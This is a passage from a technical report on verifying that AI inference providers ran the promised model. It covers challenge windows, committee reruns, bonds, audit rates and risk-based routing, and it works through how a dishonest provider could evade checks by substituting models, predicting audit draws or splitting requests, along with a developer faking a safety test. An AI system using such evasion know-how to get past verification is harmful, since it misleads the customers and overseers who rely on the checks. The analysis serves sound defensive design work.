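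A proof may include its own settings, such as the number of checks to perform, and a careless verifier will accept any values. Song's tests on a small model included a proof that specified only four checks of one kind, as well as real 4-bit weights, skipped layers, a shortened context and an altered hidden prompt. The verifier rejected all 13 attacks and accepted the honest proof. Any acceptance procedure should include tests like these, but they only cover attacks that someone has thought of.

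Mistakes in generating the random challenges can be the most damaging, because they undermine every check at once. In the sum-check example, the prover has to send its polynomial before it learns that *k* is 4. Suppose a bug leaves the polynomial out of the hash that determines *k*. The prover can then work out *k* first and send 40 + 26*k*. This polynomial equals 40 at 0 and 66 at 1, which add up to the false total of 106. At 4 it equals 144, as the committed values require, so the checker accepts the wrong product.

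Even a correct hash isn't enough if the sample is small. If half of SLP's blocks were wrong, a provider that could retry would need about eight attempts to get three random samples that all miss the wrong blocks. Song puts this search time at 12.5 milliseconds, which is why SLP needs its random numbers from an outside source.

A system can leak private data even when its results are correct. Merbaum and colleagues found that a published extension of Slalom, designed to prepare the masks with less computation, can leak information about the customer's input. The firm would have no sign of this flaw because every result would still be correct.

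Computer-checked mathematics removes some of these risks but doesn't cover the whole system. Song's Lean files contain 696 checked definitions and theorems, but they don't prove that the software builds the same equations the theorems describe, so the software could still omit a constraint. A provider should therefore keep enough of each record to generate a new proof if someone finds a flaw in the old system, and the firm's software should be able to reject proofs from versions with known flaws.

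### What remains of the argument about speed

When a proof took hours, anyone who needed an answer the same day had to rely on another check until the proof was ready. Short requests to a model that FlashProve supports no longer need that interim check if the customer can wait 80 seconds. The provider could then skip the hardware layer, unless the provider needs an enclave to keep the prompt private.

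A faster layer is still useful when the user expects an immediate reply, as in a chat, or when a trading agent has to act within seconds. Making proofs another ten times as fast would cut proving time to about 6 seconds, but FlashProve's check would still take 17 seconds. Removing the delay therefore requires speeding up the verifier as well as the prover.

For most services, the stronger argument against proving every reply is now the GPU time it takes. At FlashProve's ratio, proving even one reply in a hundred could take nearly as much GPU time as processing all the prompts, whereas an enclave adds a few per cent. It still makes sense to run a lightweight check on every reply and prove some of them, but the provider can deliver those proofs within minutes. If a customer has to wait a week in such a scheme, the delay comes from the time allowed for challenges rather than from generating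 proofs.

The law firm's position has changed less. It can't buy a full proof until a public prover can handle both a long lease and the model the firm pays for. Until then, the enclave's signature will remain its only evidence unless someone reruns the model.

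## Setting up the challenge layer

Rerunning the model can show that a reply is wrong even if its enclave signature is valid, and designs that combine trusted hardware with challenges tend to assume that someone will do this. But a challenger needs the prompt, the weights and suitable hardware, and often nobody outside the provider has all three.

### Who is able to challenge

In Chan and colleagues' protocol, only the enclave can read the lease, and the signed report contains only the lease's hash. Outsiders can't recover the lease from the hash, so they have nothing to run. Chan and colleagues point out that a dispute usually reveals only some intermediate values, not the prompt, but a challenger needs the whole prompt to find out whether there is anything to dispute.

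This undermines their security argument. They give the chance of catching a cheat as 1 − (1 − *ρ*)(1 − *P*), where *ρ* is the chance that the contract demands a proof and *P* is the chance that a challenger notices. With one honest challenger, they assume *P* is close to 1, so cheating almost always loses money. If nobody outside can read the prompt, *P* is 0 and the chance of catching a cheat falls to *ρ*, which is about 1%.

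Public prompts are an exception because anyone can hash a prediction market's question, confirm that the hash matches the one in the signed report, and rerun the model on the question. Outsiders can also guess short private prompts by hashing likely candidates until one matches. To prevent this, the firm's software can add a secret random number to the prompt before hashing, and disclose the number only to a challenger the firm chooses.

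A challenger can download the public weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but in 16-bit form they take up 810 gigabytes, more than the memory of eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. The challenger may also need the same type of GPU as the provider. When Alves and colleagues tested EigenAI, all the hashes from 10,000 runs on H100 GPUs matched, but none matched between an H100 and an A100.

### Giving challengers access

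The simplest choice of challenger is the law firm itself. It has the lease, it cares about the answer, and the hash shows that it reran the model on the same lease it sent. Few law firms can run a model of this size, so it would probably hire a second company to do it. That company could read the lease unless it also used an enclave. The firm would also check only its own replies, so a provider could cheat customers who never check theirs without being caught.

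Customers can also be dishonest. In *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing*, Lee, António and Khan (2024) consider a customer who falsely reports a failed attestation to avoid paying after the provider has started work. They prevent this by making the customer record the result of the attestation check before the work begins. That can't work for a dispute about the reply, which doesn't exist until the work is done, so a customer who challenges a reply should also have to post a bond.

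Another option is to release the prompt when someone disputes the reply. But an outsider would then have to object before seeing the prompt, with no grounds for suspicion. If any objection were enough to release the prompt, anyone willing to post the challenger's bond could read a stranger's lease. The firm could decide who gets the prompt, but then nobody could challenge without its help, and it would have to trust the recipients to keep the lease secret.

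The third option is to recompute the reply inside other enclaves. EigenAI does this in four steps:

1. The network draws a committee, weighted by how much money each member has deposited.
2. Each member's enclave assembles the decryption key from its shares, decrypts the request and reruns it.
3. The member votes on whether the new reply is identical to the provider's.
4. If at least two-thirds vote yes, the reply stands. Otherwise, the provider loses its deposit.

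Alves and colleagues write that a single honest rerun is enough to detect fraud, but one honest committee member can't overturn a reply alone. For security, they assume that honest parties hold at least two-thirds of the deposited money, the enclaves are sound, and too few key holders collude to rebuild the key. The voting rule can also penalize honest providers. If 11 of 30 members vote falsely, the 19 honest votes fall short of two-thirds, and the provider loses its deposit even though most of the committee confirmed its reply.

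Anyone may request a rerun, but outsiders see only encrypted records and have no reason to pick one over another. EigenAI therefore adds "light audits", in which a customer or watchdog asks a few randomly chosen members to rerun a reply, without penalties. Differing replies are grounds for a full challenge. Alves and colleagues set out to measure what both kinds of check cost, but they report figures only for reproducibility and speed.

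EigenAI doesn't fully protect the lease either. Alves and colleagues state that the provider never sees the prompt in readable form, but the provider runs the model on the prompt, encrypts the record afterwards, and doesn't have to supply an attestation for the run. The firm should insist that the provider use an enclave too. Recomputing in enclaves also makes the challenge layer depend on hardware, although the layer is meant to catch broken hardware. That dependence mainly threatens privacy, because the verdict still holds if enough members are honest. EigenAI limits the damage by changing the key periodically and refusing to rebuild retired keys, so the network must keep each key until every challenge window that depends on it has closed.

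### Narrowing a dispute

opML locates an error by repeated halving. Suppose a run has 16 steps and the provider made an error at step 11. Both sides accept the starting state, *S*₀, and disagree about *S*₁₆. They compare *S*₈ and agree, so the error is in steps 9 to 16. They then disagree about *S*₁₂, agree about *S*₁₀ and disagree about *S*₁₁, so the error is at step 11. This takes four rounds (log₂ 16), and doubling the length of the run would add one more.

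A cheating provider can't escape detection by lying about the midpoints. Whatever it answers, the remaining stretch begins with a state both sides accept and ends with one they dispute. Eventually that stretch is a single step, which the referee can run.

Narrowing a dispute over the firm's 500-token reply to a token, then a layer, a matrix product and finally an operation takes 34 rounds. If both sides must send a message in each round, and each has an hour to do so, the dispute could last 68 hours. A side that misses a deadline loses the dispute.

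Longer messages can replace most of these rounds. *Verde* sends all the hashes at once instead of halving, which is quicker because its disputes involve fewer than 100 checkpoints at a time. For the firm's reply, each side could send 500 hashes, one per token, which take up 16 kilobytes. Each would then send 126 hashes for the layers at the first token where the hashes differ, and nine for the matrix products in the disputed layer. These three exchanges replace 20 rounds. A smart contract would still need the other 14 to reach a single operation, but an ordinary computer acting as referee could add up the 16,384 terms itself. With that referee, the dispute would take at most six hours.

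### Giving the same job to several providers

*Verde* uses this kind of dispute in a scheme called refereed delegation, in which the customer gives the same job to two or more providers from the start. If their replies match, the customer accepts the result. If not, a referee, which can be the customer's own computer, finds the first operation where the runs differ. In a dispute over training, the referee must first find the training step where the runs first differ, then look for the operation within that step.

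Each provider's record of an operation names the operation and lists hashes of its inputs and outputs. What the referee does next depends on where the two records differ:

- **The operation or its connections.** The referee checks them against the structure of the model that the customer specified.
- **An input.** The referee traces it back to the committed weights, or to an earlier operation that both sides agree on.
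- **Only the output.** The referee runs the operation.

In the 405-billion-parameter model, a typical weight matrix takes up about 537 megabytes, so an office computer could run the disputed operation.

The customer can get the correct reply as long as one provider is honest, because every provider that lies loses its dispute with the honest one. But no dispute arises if all the providers return the same wrong reply, as two resellers could if both substituted the 70-billion-parameter model. The customer should choose providers that are unlikely to collude or share a data centre, and have each commit to its reply before seeing the others'.

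Refereed delegation at least doubles the computation for every request, while an optimistic check recomputes only the replies that a challenger picks. With refereed delegation, the firm finds out about a disagreement as soon as both replies arrive, but every provider can read the lease unless they all use enclaves.

*Verde*'s experiments measured the slowdown from its reproducible operators, but not the time or cost of a dispute. The slowdown reached 218% when a 1-billion-parameter Llama model ran on an older T4 GPU. The software guarantees matching results only when the model runs on a single GPU, so it doesn't yet cover the 405-billion-parameter model. The developer dcolley's survey *Verifiable AI Inference* (2026) lists Verde as running on the main network of Gensyn, the company that developed it, as of April 2026.

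### Checking by peers

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a network in which the machines that serve a model also check one another. The network splits the model into consecutive segments, each held by a group of machines. For every request, a verifiable random draw picks one machine in each group to run the segment and several others to check it. The checkers, like TOPLOC's, process the finished text in one pass.

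Each checker must commit to its own results before it receives the ones it is checking. It must later reveal its results at randomly chosen positions. A checker that skipped the work would have no matching results to reveal.

Wang and colleagues estimate that checking a reply takes about 1% as much work as producing it. In their test of a 7-billion-parameter model with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply, producing the reply took 1,278 milliseconds and checking it took 33, or 2.6% as long. The saving is much smaller for a long lease with a short reply, because each checker must process the whole lease. If the lease has 10,000 tokens, the reply has 500, and writing a token takes ten times as much work as reading one, each full check would take 70% as much work as the original run.

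The prototype ran on ten machines, including Nvidia GPUs and Macs. It caught at least 99.8% of each kind of simulated attack but wrongly rejected 1.9% of honest runs. At that rate, a service with a million replies a day would have about 19,000 false alarms from a single round of checks.

VeriLLM needs an honest majority across the network, but not in every committee, because a rejected provider can appeal to a larger one. Under the paper's formula, an appeal needs 26 checkers to be at least 99% reliable if 80% of the machines are honest, and 231 if only 60% are.

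The appeal protects providers better than customers. If 40% of the machines collude, they will have a majority on a three-member committee about 35% of the time and can then approve a wrong reply, which the provider has no reason to appeal. An outvoted honest checker can ask for a second round, but the suggested payments cover only appeals by rejected providers, and the customer has no role in the process.

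| Who recomputes the reply | Who else can read the lease | What must be true to overturn a wrong reply |
|---|---|---|
| The firm | Any company it hires to run the model | The firm checks this reply and can afford the rerun |
| Outsiders, after the prompt is released | Everyone who receives the prompt | Someone objects before reading it |
| A committee in enclaves (EigenAI) | The code in the enclaves | Someone requests the rerun, and more than a third of the committee votes honestly |
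| Several providers (Verde) | Every provider | At least one provider is honest |
| Peers (VeriLLM) | Checkers of the first segment; later ones see internal values | Most of the committee is honest, or someone appeals and most of the network is honest |

### The verifier's dilemma

If no provider cheats, challengers pay to rerun replies and win nothing, so they have reason to stop, which makes cheating profitable. This is called the verifier's dilemma. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (Landis, 2023) models it as a game between one provider and one challenger.

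In Landis's main example, a successful cheat gains 24 times the provider's bond, and a check costs 1/24 of the bond. With a $1,000 bond, the provider gains $24,000 by cheating, and a check costs about $42. A challenger that proves a cheat receives half the bond, or $500. Checking therefore breaks even when one result in 12 is false, and cheating breaks even when the challenger skips one check in 25. At exactly those rates, neither the provider nor the challenger can gain by changing how often it cheats or checks.

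In Landis's solution, the provider cheats about 30% of the time. That pattern wouldn't last, because the challenger would then do better to check every result. The main conclusion still holds: there is no stable outcome in which the provider is always honest and the challenger always checks.

Checking an AI reply can cost much less than $42. If a rerun costs 5 cents and the reward is $500, checking is profitable if at least one reply in 10,000 is wrong. That should deter a provider that substitutes models to save on computation, because it has to cheat often to save much, but it won't deter one that wants to alter a single important reply, such as an answer in a safety test. Adding challengers doesn't necessarily help. If ten race for the same reward, each wins a tenth of the time, so checking is profitable only if at least one reply in 1,000 is wrong.

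The evidence for the dilemma is mostly theoretical so far. Landis noted in 2023 that it had not yet caused practical problems, because rollups had not opened the provider's role to outsiders. Some parties also check results for their own reasons. *Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) gives the example of applications that watch a rollup to avoid losing money on false results, and a large customer of an AI service might do the same.

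A contract could check a random share of results itself, but in Landis's example it would have to check more than 96% of them to deter cheating. The alternative is to test the challengers. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes sending rollup challengers random tests and penalising those that answer wrongly or late. Arbitrum, a large rollup, introduced similar tests. *Proof of Diligence* (2024) argues that challengers must supply evidence of their work.

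A correct answer doesn't prove that the challenger did the computation, because it may have copied the answer from someone else. It also doesn't prove that the challenger would object to a wrong reply, because a bribed challenger could pass every test and still stay silent about one. With AI models, each test also requires a full run of the model and access to a prompt.

**Planted errors.** Truebit, a system for outsourcing computation, makes its nodes occasionally post false results so that challengers have something to find. Landis objects that someone has to pay for the bonds lost this way, and that if only certain nodes plant errors, challengers may check only those nodes. Planting errors doesn't make checking cheaper either. At 5 cents a check and $500 a reward, the scheme has to plant one error in every 10,000 replies for challengers to break even, so it pays out as much as the checks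 cost. The scheme also can't give a real client the wrong date, so the errors have to go into invented requests that challengers can't tell from real ones.

Landis also suggests hiding rewards that only a proper check would uncover. For example, a scheme could pay a challenger whenever the hash of the trace and the challenger's name starts with certain digits. This avoids false replies, but it requires traces that are identical on every machine.

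**Bonds on challengers** deter baseless challenges, which waste the provider's time and delay settlement. But they also discourage honest challengers. The firm would have to lock up money to dispute a reply that cost it a few cents, and could lose that money if the scheme treated an honest rounding difference as an error.

The penalty for cheating also depends on how a scheme divides a losing provider's bond. In Landis's model, the challenger receives half and the protocol destroys the rest. If the challenger received all of it, a provider about to be caught could have an accomplice challenge first and recover the whole bond. Even when the protocol destroys half, the accomplice can recover the other half, so a designer should count only the destroyed part as the penalty.

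The most dependable arrangement is probably to pay a few named challengers for every check, whether or not they find an error, and to require evidence that they did the work, as VeriLLM does. Customers should also be able to challenge the replies they receive. Someone still has to pay for the checks, and bribery remains a risk.

### Choosing the challenge window

Rollups usually allow seven days for challenges. Chan and colleagues cite that figure for earlier designs but don't set a length for their own challenge window.

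Computation takes up very little of the seven-day window. A challenger might need about 15 minutes to load and hash the 405-billion-parameter model and a few more to check the reply. The rest of the window allows for delays and attacks. According to *Accountable Safety for Rollups*, security requires that an honest challenger is always watching and that nobody can keep its objection off the blockchain. The window therefore has to outlast any likely outage among the challengers and any period for which an attacker could block an objection. Neither length is easy to calculate, so seven days is best seen as a safety margin.

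Blocked messages are less of a risk when a scheme uses an escrow agent instead of a blockchain, so staffing may determine the minimum challenge window. If the challengers work only on weekdays, a reply sent on the Friday evening before a public holiday needs a window of about four days. With automatic checks and someone always on call, one day could be enough.

If the firm is the only challenger, the challenge window has to last until the firm becomes suspicious. But it might not learn that the date was wrong until the landlord objects months later, and no practical window is that long. So when the reply arrives, the firm should decide whether to have it rerun.

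The window limits only when a challenge can start. If someone objects in the last hour of a seven-day window and the dispute takes 68 hours, the reply isn't final until almost ten days after the window opens. The firm has to allow for both periods in deciding when to give notice.

### Services with closed models

A company that keeps its weights secret may have no independent challengers. In that case, customers can't treat a seven-day window without challenges as evidence that the outputs are correct. The company could give an auditor access to the weights inside an enclave or an isolated room like Cankaya's, but customers would then depend on one auditor, which the company would probably choose and pay.

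Customers could instead have the right to demand a proof of inference for any reply they receive. They wouldn't need the weights or any evidence of cheating, and they wouldn't have to show the prompt to a challenger. The provider would lose its bond if it didn't deliver a valid proof by a deadline. A small fee could cover the GPU time and discourage pointless demands. This could already work for requests that FlashProve can prove, though not yet for the firm's lease.

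## Deciding how much to check

If a provider may have to prove any reply it sends, whether cheating is profitable depends on how likely a check is and how much the provider loses by failing one. A designer can raise either, but more frequent checks take more GPU time, and a larger bond ties up more of the provider's money.

### How large the bond has to be

Suppose a provider gains *G* from a wrong reply if nobody notices, and loses a bond of *L* if somebody does. If *P* is the chance that somebody notices, the expected profit from cheating is

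(1 − *P*)*G* − *PL*.

Cheating loses money on average when (1 − *P*)*G* < *PL*, the condition Chan and colleagues use, so the bond must exceed *G*(1 − *P*)/*P*.

An agent might manage $50,000, all of which a provider could take by sending one false reply. If a contract requires a proof for 1% of replies and no challenger can read the prompts, *P* is 0.01. The bond must then exceed 99 times the gain, or $4.95 million, which is a lot to lock up for a business that sells replies for a fraction of a cent.

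The formula assumes a provider keeps nothing if it fails the audit. Virani assumes the provider keeps the gain and loses only the bond, so the bond must exceed *G*/*P*, or $5 million. The two versions barely differ at a 1% audit rate, but at 50% the formula gives $50,000 and Virani's version gives $100,000. Virani's version is safer when a payment can't be reversed.

A provider that only wants to save on computation is much easier to deter. Chan and colleagues put the cost of a 70-billion-parameter model at $0.90 per million tokens and that of an 8-billion-parameter model at $0.10. Substituting the smaller model saves 0.08 cents on a 1,000-token reply. At a 1% audit rate, the provider would send about 100 such replies before one was audited, saving about 8 cents in total.

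Audits take time, and the provider can keep cheating until the first result arrives. If that takes a day and the service sends a million replies a day, the provider could save $800 by cheating. A $1,000 bond would still deter it, even if the contract audited only one reply in 10,000.

### Cheating more than once

As with sampled blocks, the chance of catching a provider that cheats on *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. At a 1% audit rate, the chance reaches 63% after 100 false replies and 99% after 459. If the provider cheats on only one reply in ten, reaching 99% takes about 4,600 replies in total.

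However, a provider can lose its bond only once. Suppose it sends 100 false replies, each worth $50,000, before the contract selects any of them for audit. It can expect to keep about $4.95 million from the replies that aren't audited. It also has a 63% chance of losing its bond. If the bond is $4.95 million, just large enough to deter a single false reply, the expected loss is only $3.1 million, which leaves an expected profit of about $1.8 million.

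The contract should therefore limit the total at stake in replies still waiting for the draw. If that total never exceeds $50,000, a provider that spreads it over more replies only raises its chance of losing the bond.

Bonds don't help much when the cheat's motive isn't money, as with a developer whose model has to pass a safety test or a state with a hidden weapons programme. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists checking compliance with "AI pacing requirements" among the possible uses of proofs. In such cases the designer has to rely on detection alone. Auditing 1% of replies is enough if the violation continues over thousands of them, but if a single reply matters, the provider should always have to prove it.

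### Drawing after the provider has committed

These calculations all assume that the provider can't predict which replies the contract will audit. But Chan and colleagues' published algorithm computes the draw from a random seed and the current block number, neither of which depends on the replies. If the provider can work out the result for future blocks, it can hold back a batch containing false replies until a block whose draw selects nothing. At a 1% audit rate, 99 blocks in 100 select nothing. A verifiable random function prevents this only if somebody other than the provider holds its secret key, and Chan and colleagues don't specify who holds it.

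Computing the draw from a hash of the batch doesn't solve the problem either, because the provider can retry privately until the draw misses its faked replies. At a 1% audit rate, the first draw misses any given reply 99% of the time. Song's proofs withstand such retries because they take enough samples, but one reply in 100 is too few.

A sound procedure would have these steps:

1. The provider sends each reply with a signed receipt.
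2. It combines the records of all the replies in a batch into one hash and publishes it. Each record includes the commitment to the trace, if the scheme has one.
3. Each customer's software confirms that its own reply is in the batch. For a batch of a million replies, this takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.
4. After a fixed delay, a random number appears that nobody could have known at step 2.
5. The number determines which replies the provider must prove, and a missing proof counts as a failed one.

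The contract selects only from replies in the batch, so without step 3 a provider could leave out every false reply and then prove whatever the contract selected. A customer whose reply is missing can use the signed receipt to show that the provider omitted it.

A program that needs little compute could score every reply and send the worst ones to an audit. These audits can supplement random ones but can't replace them, because a provider can train its substitute model to fool the scorer. In a simulation by Chan and colleagues, a scoring model gave the genuine 70-billion-parameter model 0.91 and an 8-billion-parameter model trained to score well 0.89. Human evaluators gave them 0.88 and 0.52.

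### What the audits cost

At the overhead Pogorelec reports for FlashProve, proving 1% of replies adds GPU time equal to 72–94% of what the provider spends reading prompts. The table shows the added time at other rates.

| Audit rate | Added GPU time, as a multiple of prompt reading | Bond that deters one $50,000 cheat | False replies for a 99% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.007 to 0.009 | $500 million | 46,050 |
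| 0.1% | 0.07 to 0.09 | $50 million | 4,603 |
| 1% | 0.7 to 0.9 | $4.95 million | 459 |
| 10% | 7 to 9 | $450,000 | 44 |
| 100% | 72 to 94 | None | 1 |

The added cost looks smaller when compared with the price of a reply, because most of that price covers writing text rather than reading it. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, a proof of 1,024 tokens costs about 0.8 cents, so a 1% audit rate adds 0.008 cents to each reply. At $0.90 per million tokens, the reply costs about 0.09 cents, so the audits add roughly 8%. Checking the proofs takes very little compute. A service with a million replies a day would produce 10,000 proofs, which three processor threads could verify within the day.

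Since a higher audit rate allows a smaller bond, there is a rate at which the two together cost least. Let *i* be the yearly interest on the money in the bond, *N* the number of replies a year and *c* the cost of one proof. The yearly cost is then *iG*(1 − *P*)/*P* for the bond plus *NcP* for the proofs, and the total is lowest when

*P* = √(*iG*/*Nc*).

This gives an audit rate of about 3% if interest is 5%, the possible gain is $50,000 and the service sends a million replies a day. The bond is about $1.6 million, and the interest and the proofs each cost between $80,000 and $85,000 a year. At a 1% audit rate, the total yearly cost would be about $276,000 instead of $166,000. A smaller service should audit a larger share of its replies because it spreads the cost of the bond over fewer replies.

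Rerunning a finished reply takes about as much GPU time as processing the same text once as input. For the price of proving 1% of replies, a provider could pay someone to rerun about 72% of them, and the bond needed to deter a cheat who stands to gain $50,000 would fall to under $20,000. Rerunning suits public models and public questions better than confidential leases.

### The published figures for Optimistic TEE-Rollups

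Chan and colleagues report that their design takes 0.8 seconds per reply on average, costs $0.07, and reaches 99% of the throughput of a centralised service. All three figures come from simulations, and none follows from the formulas and inputs in the paper.

The design's formula for the average delay is the time in the enclave plus the audit rate times the proving time. If a proof takes 1,200 seconds and the audit rate is 1%, proving adds an average of 12 seconds. That reduces the reported 1,400-fold speed-up over proving everything to about 100-fold. The 1,200-second figure is for a 7-billion-parameter model, while the design's tests use a 70-billion-parameter model.

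Faster provers have since brought the formula's result close to the reported figure. Merbaum and colleagues cite 58.8 seconds for a FlashProve proof, so a 1% audit rate adds an average of 0.6 seconds to the half-second that Chan and colleagues allow for the enclave. Of every 100 customers, 99 wait half a second and one waits about a minute, so no one waits the average of 1.1 seconds. The formula also doesn't measure the time to final acceptance, because it counts no delay for replies that skip the proof but stay open to challenge.

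The $0.07 covers publishing the data and checking a signature on the blockchain. Chan and colleagues put the cost of checking a proof there at $45, so a 1% audit rate should add $0.45 and bring the total to $0.52.

The $45 doesn't fit their other inputs, though. They estimate that checking a proof takes 350,000 units of gas and checking a signature takes 40,000. At $45 per proof and $0.02 per signature, the price per unit of gas is about 257 times higher for the proof. At the signature's rate, checking a proof would cost about 18 cents, and auditing 1% of replies would add only 0.2 cents per reply. The reported total would then be about right, but the blockchain cost of proving every reply would be only about three times that of their design, instead of more than 600 times.

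The throughput figure is the least plausible. The enclave's 15% overhead alone would bring it down to 87%. The 99% seems to be the share of requests that are not audited, which ignores the computation needed to prove the rest. Chan and colleagues put the overhead of proving at 1,000 times or more, so proving 1% of replies would take ten times as much computation as generating all of them. If the same GPUs did both jobs, throughput would fall to about 9%. With FlashProve and the smaller enclave losses that others have measured, throughput would be 49% to 57% for reading prompts, and higher for services that mostly write long replies.

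These formulas assume that the contract audits 1% of replies, but with batches of 100 the algorithm audits only 0.01%, because it proves one reply per selected batch. The audits then take under 1% as much GPU time as reading the prompts, but the bond needed to deter a $50,000 cheat rises from $4.95 million to about $500 million.

A provider that substitutes the model in every reply still has only a 1% chance of being caught in each batch of 100 replies, so the chance of detection reaches 99% after 459 batches, or 45,900 replies. A provider that fakes one reply per batch could expect to send about 10,000 false replies before an audit found one. A designer can avoid this by selecting replies for audit individually rather than by batch.

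### Routing requests by risk

A single audit rate treats a question about the weather like an order to sell shares. Virani's AZR instead gives each request a risk score and uses the score to choose the checks. The score is

*R* = *αV* + *βA* + *γD*,

where each of *V*, *A* and *D* lies between 0 and 1. *V* is the money at risk divided by a maximum that the operators set. *A* measures how exposed the provider is to attack, and falls if the provider has a good record, a fresh attestation and few disputes. *D* measures how sensitive the data is. The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* add up to 1, and Virani's evaluation uses 0.41, 0.29 and 0.30.

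Two thresholds, at 0.30 and 0.70, divide the requests into three tiers. Below 0.30, the provider only has to run the request in an enclave. From 0.30, the provider also commits to the trace, so that challengers can dispute the reply. From 0.70, the provider must also supply a proof of inference. The table applies these rules to five requests, with a maximum of $100,000. The values of *A* and *D* are illustrative.

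| Request | *V* | *A* | *D* | Score | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A casual chat question | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 | Enclave |
| A decision on a $50,000 position, using public data | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.26 | Enclave |
| A $100,000 trade, using public data | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.47 | Enclave and challengers |
| The law firm's lease, with $20,000 at stake | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | Enclave and challengers |
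| A $100,000 trade, using confidential data and a less trusted provider | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.705 | Enclave, challengers and proof |

Virani argues that a chat question and an agent managing a $50,000 position shouldn't get the same checks, but with these parameters they do. Even the largest trade on public data gets a proof only if *A* is at its maximum of 1, because 0.41 plus 0.29 only just reaches 0.70. This happens because adding the scores lets a low score on one risk offset a high score on another. Virani acknowledges that a rule based on the largest component would capture some of what the sum misses, but considers it much harder to calibrate. A simple safeguard would be to require a proof whenever the money at risk exceeds a fixed amount, whatever the other scores are.

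The lease's confidentiality raises the score enough to bring in challengers, but they have to read the lease to check the output. Sensitive requests should go from the enclave straight to a proof, or to challengers who work inside enclaves. A designer should also correct the definition of *A*. Virani describes freshness as the time since the last attestation, so an older attestation would lower the risk score.

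A score makes the scheme easy to adjust. If researchers publish a new attack on enclaves, the operators can move requests out of the enclave-only tier by lowering the first threshold, without changing any software.

### What AZR saves

Virani estimates that AZR uses 61% less gas than proving every reply from a model with 110 million parameters, if 40% of requests fall in the lowest tier, 40% in the middle one and 20% in the highest. For each tier, the estimate includes only the gas for the layer that tier adds. But a request in the highest tier also needs an attestation and a commitment to the trace, and the contract has to process both.

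| Tier | Share of requests | Virani's charge (thousand gas) | Charge for all its layers (thousand gas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | 40% | 50 | 50 |
| Enclave and challengers | 40% | 150 | 200 |
| Enclave, challengers and proof | 20% | 280 | 480 |
| Average | | 136 | 196 |

Proving every reply takes 280,000 units, so the corrected saving is 30%. Virani gets 61% by lowering the average from 136,000 to 103,000, on the grounds that ten requests share one transaction, and by comparing the result with 265,000 instead of 280,000. But sharing a transaction can't bring the total below 136,000, because the formula adds each request's share of the transaction's overhead to that figure.

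The result depends heavily on the gas figures Virani assumes. The paper's comparison table gives 21,000 units of gas for an optimistic commitment, not 150,000. With that figure, the average falls to about 119,000 and the saving is 58%. But Espresso Systems reported about 260,000 units for checking an Amazon enclave's attestation, even when using a proof to reduce the gas needed. If AZR's attestations used that much, its average would be 406,000, and proving every reply would use less gas than sorting requests by risk.

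Gas also excludes the work of producing the proofs, which now matters more. Proving 20% of replies with FlashProve would take 14 to 19 times as much GPU time as reading all the prompts, far more than most services could spare.

Virani's figure of 48 minutes for a proof is also misleading. It is exactly 20% of Virani's four-hour estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model, so it averages those four hours over all requests, including the 80% that get no proof. By that estimate, a customer in the highest tier would wait the full four hours. The figures for the two smaller models follow the same pattern.

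There is a similar mix-up in the claim that 80% of requests finish within five seconds. The 80% includes the middle tier, where replies can still be challenged for days. Only the lowest tier, with 40% of requests, reaches final acceptance within five seconds. If provisional replies count as finished, the figure should be close to 100%, because customers in the highest tier receive provisional replies just as quickly.

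### Gaming the score

The score is only as reliable as the values that go into it. If the last request in the first AZR table were declared at $98,000 instead of $100,000, its score would fall from 0.705 to 0.697 and it would no longer get a proof. Splitting the trade into ten orders of $10,000 would lower each order's score to 0.336. If *A* and *D* were both 0.3, the split would leave every order with only an enclave.

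A customer who understates the value of their own request mostly puts their own money at risk. The danger is greater when whoever states the value isn't the one who would lose the money. A fund manager might understate a client's trade to save on fees, or a dishonest provider might run the agent that makes the request.

Virani's answer is to make the requester post a deposit that grows with the score. Understating the value then reduces the deposit only a little, and the provider still has a bond to lose. Virani's rule compares the bond only with this saving, but a dishonest provider understates the value to escape the proof, and may gain the whole $100,000.

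The provider's bond is also proportional to the score. Virani scales it so that the expected penalty exceeds the score times the maximum value. For the $100,000 trade on public data, with a score of 0.47, a bond of about $47,000 would meet this rule if challengers detect nearly every false reply. But a provider that cheated to take the full $100,000 and lost its bond would still gain more than twice what it lost. A provider with a long, clean record posts only about half as much, which gives providers a reason to build up a clean record before one large theft. Covering the full gain in every case would require bonds about five times as large.

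Splitting requests among several customers' accounts is harder to prevent, and Virani leaves it as an open problem. Three measures would help:

- The contract that holds the money can report the value at risk, so that nobody has to declare it.
- The same contract can refuse to pay out more than the value on which the score was based.
- The scheme can add up all the requests that affect one account or one asset over a day, whoever sends them.

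Even with honest inputs, some requests end up in the wrong tier. In Virani's test, 4.3% of high-risk requests landed in the middle tier. If high-risk requests make up 20% of traffic, about 8,600 of every million requests would be misplaced this way. The true rate could be higher, because Virani tested the score on 10,000 synthetic requests labelled by the same policy that defines the score. Virani acknowledges that the test measures how well the score reproduces the policy, not how well it predicts losses.

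Routing has another weakness that random audits avoid, because the provider knows a request's tier before it answers. If the provider has a stolen signing key, it can cheat on every request in the lowest tier without risk, since nobody will rerun or prove those replies. The lowest tier is 40% of the traffic in Virani's example. A bond can't deter this cheating either, because no check in that tier would cause the provider to lose it.

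A scheme can avoid such a safe zone by using the value at stake to set the audit rate instead of the tier. Chan and colleagues suggest this, but give only the two extremes of no proofs and a proof every time. The deterrence condition gives the rates in between, since it requires *P* to exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*).

| Gain from one false reply | Audit rate needed with a $100,000 bond | Audit rate needed with a $1 million bond |
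|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
| $1,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| $50,000 | 33% | 4.8% |
| $1 million | 91% | 50% |

Chan and colleagues would require a proof for every trade of $1,000. The table shows that requiring a proof 1% of the time would be enough to deter a provider with a $100,000 bond. Their rule still makes sense for a customer who wants to stop a false reply rather than deter one, as long as the trade waits for the proof.

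### Tiers in Nesa and ERC-8004

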